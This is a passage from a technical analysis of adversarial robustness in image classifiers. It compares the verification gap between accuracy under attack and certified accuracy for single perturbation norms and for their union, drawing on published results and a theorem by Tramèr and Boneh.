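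For example, suppose a network has 80% accuracy under attack and 70% certified accuracy for each of three types. Each type alone has a gap of 10 points. The gap for the union depends on which images fail:

| Overlap between the types | Union accuracy under attack (%) | Certified union accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same images fail in every type | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Failures are independent | 51.2 | 34.3 | 16.9 |
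| Attacks break the same images, but a different 10% lack a certificate in each type | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Every surviving image without a certificate in one type falls to an attack of another | 70 | 70 | 0 |

If failures are independent across perturbation types, the gap for k types is 0.8ᵏ − 0.7ᵏ. It grows from 10 points for one type to 16.9 for three and about 17 for four, then shrinks. With ten types it is 7.9 points, because only 10.7% of images survive all the attacks and 2.8% have all the certificates. But proofs cover less of the apparent robustness as types are added, because the certified share of surviving images keeps falling, from 87.5% for one type to 67.0% for three and 26.3% for ten.

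If the same images fail in every type, both the gap and the share stay the same however many types there are.

### How far failures coincide

In tests on real images, failures under different perturbation types are much closer to overlapping completely than to being independent. The table compares the measured union accuracy with the product of the three separate accuracies, which is the union accuracy expected if failures were independent. RAMP is the adversarial training method of Jiang and Singh, and CURE-Scratch is the full method of Jiang and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

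| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max", MNIST, under attack | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 52.4 | 25.1 |
| RAMP, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255, under attack | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| RAMP, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 2/255, under attack | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 28.1 |
| CURE-Scratch, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255, certified | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 | 3.1 |
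| CURE-Scratch, CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 2/255, certified | 30.6 | 31.4 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 3.5 |

Part of this overlap is trivial, since an image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation fails in every norm. CURE-Scratch correctly classifies only 49.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. If failures in different norms were independent among those correctly classified images, its certified union accuracy would be about 12.6%, still less than half the measured 26.3%. Tramèr and Boneh also found that, on most images, their networks were robust to either all perturbation types or none. They suggest that some images are inherently easier to classify robustly.

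The overlap shrinks when the types have less in common. Jiang and Singh attacked a larger RAMP network with six kinds of change not used in its training, including artificial fog, snow and elastic distortion. Its accuracy was between 40.2% and 60.3% for each kind, but 26.1% for the union. A verification gap cannot exceed the accuracy under attack, so here it could be at most 26.1 points.

If failures coincided perfectly, the weakest type would determine each union accuracy:

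verification gap of the union = lowest accuracy under attack − lowest certified accuracy

The lowest accuracy under attack and the lowest certified accuracy may belong to different perturbation types. The gap between them is never smaller than the smallest gap for a single type, or larger than the largest. Adding a type widens the gap if the new type is harder to certify than the others but no easier to attack, and narrows it if the new type is easier to attack but no harder to certify.

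### Why proofs may suffer more than attacks

An attacker needs only one harmful perturbation, whereas a proof has to cover the whole set. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, measured how often an attack in one norm stays inside the ball of another. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, every adversarial perturbation that their ℓ2 attack found at radius 0.3 also lay inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. Adding the ℓ2 ball to the ℓ∞ ball would therefore have given that attack no new adversarial perturbations. A verifier would still have to cover the ℓ2 perturbations outside the ℓ∞ ball, such as a change of 0.3 to a single pixel.

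This helps explain why the MNIST networks trained to be certifiable in ℓ∞ resisted most ℓ2 attacks but had no ℓ2 certificates. Croce and Hein conclude that empirical and provable robustness are "two distinct problems". But the overlap between the balls in practice depends on their radii. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, about 99% of the ℓ2 perturbations lay outside the same ℓ∞ ball.

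Certified training can also make a network less robust in other norms. Interval bounds grow with the sum of a neuron's absolute weights, so training for narrow intervals favours a few large weights over many small ones. This helps an ℓ1 attacker, who can then have a large effect by changing a few pixels. In Croce and Hein's tests on traffic signs, ℓ1 attacks succeeded on 60.5% of images against an ordinarily trained network, on 64.0% against one trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and on 87.8% against one trained with Wong and Kolter's certified method for ℓ∞. Because these attacks succeeded, better proofs would not remove the last network's weakness in ℓ1.

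Some of the difficulty comes from the verification tools. The exact verifier in these tests turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, which can in principle handle all three norms. In practice it is fast enough only for ℓ∞, because the preprocessing that simplifies the program is effective only for that norm. If a gap is caused by the looser ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds, tighter bounds could close it without any change to the networks.

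For randomized smoothing, the effect of adding a perturbation type depends on the pair of norms. Gaussian noise for ℓ2 and uniform noise for ℓ1 do not conflict much. Nandi and colleagues found that training on the sum of both noises improved the ordinary Gaussian certificate. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 for certification, the average ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.560 after training on the sum and 0.526 after training on Gaussian noise of the same total strength. Accuracy on unaltered images was also higher, at 61.3% compared with 56.9%. A second type may therefore do almost no harm, but adding ℓ∞ as a third may be infeasible because of the limit that Yang and colleagues proved for high dimensions.

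### A conflict between norms that affects every classifier

Certified union accuracy can also fall because no classifier is robust to all the perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. The attacker may use an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 2η or an ℓ1 perturbation of radius 2.

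Let d be 10,000, α be 2 and p₀ be 0.95, so that η is 0.02. A classifier that adds up the weak features gets a sum with mean 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so it is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ1 attack can change this sum by only 2, which leaves accuracy at 97.6%. An ℓ∞ attack changes each weak feature by 0.04 and the sum by 400, which cuts accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 0% under ℓ1 attack.

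The theorem states that every classifier has an average error of at least one half over these two perturbation sets. The proof goes as follows:

1. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature. Their mean changes from yη to −yη, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class.
2. The ℓ1 attacker subtracts 2x₀ from the strong feature, which flips its sign and uses the whole budget of 2.
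3. Let a be the probability that the classifier returns +1 when the strong feature comes from class +1 and the weak features come from class −1. Let b be the probability that it returns +1 in the reverse case.
4. Under the ℓ∞ attack, an input of class +1 becomes the mixture described by a, and an input of class −1 becomes the one described by b. The accuracy is therefore ½ · (a + 1 − b).
5. Under the ℓ1 attack, the two mixtures swap places, and the accuracy is ½ · (b + 1 − a).
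6. The two accuracies add up to exactly 1, so their average is one half. The worst perturbations in the two sets can only lower it.

Union error is never smaller than average error, so it is also at least one half. Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no classifier can have an average error below one half. They extend the result to other pairs of dual norms, and to ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and translations. In that last case the bound is slightly below one half, but it gets closer as the number of positions to which the attacker can move the strong feature grows.

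Real data are much messier than this artificial distribution, but Tramèr and Boneh suspect that real networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics with similar properties. Their CIFAR-10 results could also have other explanations. The networks trained on two perturbation types reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the conflict appeared only on new images.

Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A simple rule could send images with such pixels to a network trained on rotations and translations, and all others to one trained on ℓ∞ noise. This rule would average about 77% accuracy, but the network trained with the "avg" strategy reached only 73.0%, so the shortfall in this case came from training and not from a conflict in the data.

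A real conflict between perturbation types lowers both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. In the artificial task, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, and an exact certificate confirms all of it because the classifier is linear. Against both types, the best possible union accuracy is 50%. A classifier that always returns the same label reaches this and is trivial to certify. Both accuracies fall by 45 points, so the gap between them stays at zero. A drop in certified union accuracy is therefore not enough to support the fourth claim, which requires certified accuracy to fall by more than accuracy under attack.

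### One norm against three at small radii

Croce and Hein report upper and lower bounds on the error for each norm and for the union, so we can compare the same network's verification gap across perturbation types. The table gives this gap in percentage points for the MMR-Universal networks.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 | 13.1 | 27.4 | 9.4 |
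| Traffic signs | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |

On every dataset, the gap for the union is larger than the ℓ∞ gap and smaller than the ℓ1 gap, so adding perturbation types widens the gap when starting from ℓ∞ and narrows it when starting from ℓ1. On CIFAR-10, the verifier leaves 7.0% of images undecided in ℓ1, but most of these do not count toward the union gap because attacks in the other norms succeed on them. The MNIST gap matches the formula for perfectly coinciding failures, which subtracts the lowest certified accuracy (79.2%, in ℓ1) from the lowest accuracy under attack (87.6%, in ℓ∞) to give 8.4 points.

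These networks are a favourable case because their training covered the whole union. For a network trained for one norm, adding perturbation types can greatly widen the gap. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with Wong and Kolter's ℓ∞ method has a verification gap of 1.4 points for ℓ∞ and 48.1 points for the union, because the verifier certifies no image in ℓ1. Certified training still targeted one norm at a time when Tramèr and Boneh made their prediction, and the prediction was clearly right for such networks.

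Their own comparison of the best attack-trained network with the best certified one also supports them. The next table compares the highest accuracy under attack of any network trained only on attacks with the highest certified accuracy of any network. The gap is the difference between the two. All the networks have the same small architecture.

| Dataset | Under attack, ℓ∞ (%) | Under attack, union (%) | Certified, ℓ∞ (%) | Certified, union (%) | Gap, ℓ∞ (points) | Gap, union (points) |
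|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.3 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 79.2 | −1.1 | 16.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74.6 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 47.1 | 5.3 | 26.6 |
| Traffic signs | 68.3 | 54.8 | 63.4 | 47.6 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 35.4 | −4.5 | 12.1 |

With more perturbation types, the gap widens on all four datasets, and by more than 16 points on three of them. On those three, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks at these small radii barely lower the accuracy of a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The best certified accuracy falls by 16 to 22 points on every dataset. On traffic signs, the ℓ1 attacks also substantially lower the accuracy of the attack-trained networks, so the gap grows by only 2.3 points.

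The Fashion-MNIST gap of 26.6 points is more than twice the sum of the three single-norm gaps (5.3 for ℓ∞, 2.8 for ℓ2 and 3.9 for ℓ1). The upper limit from the arithmetic does not apply here, because the best single-norm results come from different networks, while a union certificate has to come from a single network. One network has about 80% certified accuracy in both ℓ1 and ℓ2 but only 13.2% in ℓ∞. Another has 69.3% in ℓ∞ and nothing in the other two.

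The trend is less clear when starting from ℓ1. The ℓ1 gap is 19.0 points on MNIST, 9.7 on traffic signs and 23.8 on CIFAR-10, and the gap for the union is smaller than the ℓ1 gap on all three. The evidence for growth therefore depends on starting from ℓ∞. This is reasonable because most certified defences target ℓ∞, but it means part of the growth comes from adding norms for which certification was already poor.

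These networks are also weak by current standards. The gap on CIFAR-10 is negative because the attack-trained network keeps only 47.5% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, while De Palma's larger attack-trained network keeps 73.26% at the same radius. The accuracies under ℓ1 attack may be too high, because all the ℓ1 attacks used gradients. MMR-Universal was the first method of its kind, so its union results are weak evidence of how well later methods can do.

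### Newer networks and larger radii

CURE's results depend strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10, CURE-Scratch has a certified accuracy of 61.2% for both ℓ∞ and the union at the smaller radii. At the larger radii, its certified accuracy is 34.2% for ℓ∞ and 26.3% for the union.

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, adding ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations cannot widen the verification gap for that network, because its certified accuracy stays the same and its accuracy under attack cannot rise when the attacker has more options. This does not settle the comparison between the best networks of each kind, because better-tuned networks have a certified ℓ∞ accuracy of up to about 65%, and their union accuracy is unknown.

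On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii, certified accuracy falls by 7.9 points, so the verification gap grows if accuracy under attack falls by less. Jiang and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for their image classifiers, only for a language model that they attacked by replacing words in its input and could not certify. As indirect evidence, RAMP's union accuracy under attack is only 1.4 points below its ℓ∞ accuracy, even though its ℓ1 ball is much larger. If CURE-Scratch behaves similarly, its verification gap has widened by about 6 points.

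The order of the norms supports the same conclusion. ℓ2 is by far the easiest norm for RAMP to defend, with 65.8% accuracy under attack, but the hardest for CURE-Scratch to certify, at 28.1%. Coinciding failures widen the gap in this situation, where one norm limits the attack result and another limits the proof.

A limited search found no published accuracy under attack for a union at exactly CURE's radii. The nearest figure is RAMP's 44.6% on CIFAR-10, which is not directly comparable with CURE's certified 26.3%. Both use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but the ℓ1 radius is 12 for RAMP and 1 for CURE.

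It is still possible to estimate a range. An attacker with an ℓ1 radius of 1 has fewer options than one with a radius of 12, so RAMP's union accuracy at CURE's radii should be at least 44.6%. Union accuracy also cannot exceed ℓ∞ accuracy, which was at most 48.3% for the ResNet-18 networks that Jiang and Singh trained from scratch. The best of these networks should therefore have a union accuracy between 44.6% and 48.3%. The highest certified accuracy in CURE's tests is 29.3% for the union and 36.3% for ℓ∞ alone, which gives these gaps:

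- ℓ∞ alone: 48.3 − 36.3 = 12.0 points
- Union of three norms: between 44.6 − 29.3 = 15.3 and 48.3 − 29.3 = 19.0 points

By this estimate, adding two norms widens the gap by 3.3 to 7.0 points. If the comparison includes SortNet, whose architecture suits only ℓ∞ and whose certified accuracy is 40.39%, the ℓ∞ gap falls to 7.9 points and the growth rises to between 7.4 and 11.1 points. Sampling error matters at this scale because each of CURE's certified accuracies has a margin of nearly 3 points. The ResNet-18 and CURE's CNN-7 are also different architectures, although this affects the ℓ∞ gap and the union gap alike.

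For the largest attack-trained networks, it is unclear even whether the gap grows or shrinks. The WideResNet-70-16 keeps 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack when trained for that norm, and 53.3% for the union at RAMP's radii after fine-tuning. Its best union accuracy at CURE's radii could be anywhere between these values, so the gap is 29.3 points for ℓ∞ and between 24.0 and 36.3 points for the union. Attacking this network and CURE's own networks at CURE's radii would resolve this, and would take far less computation than the certificates did.
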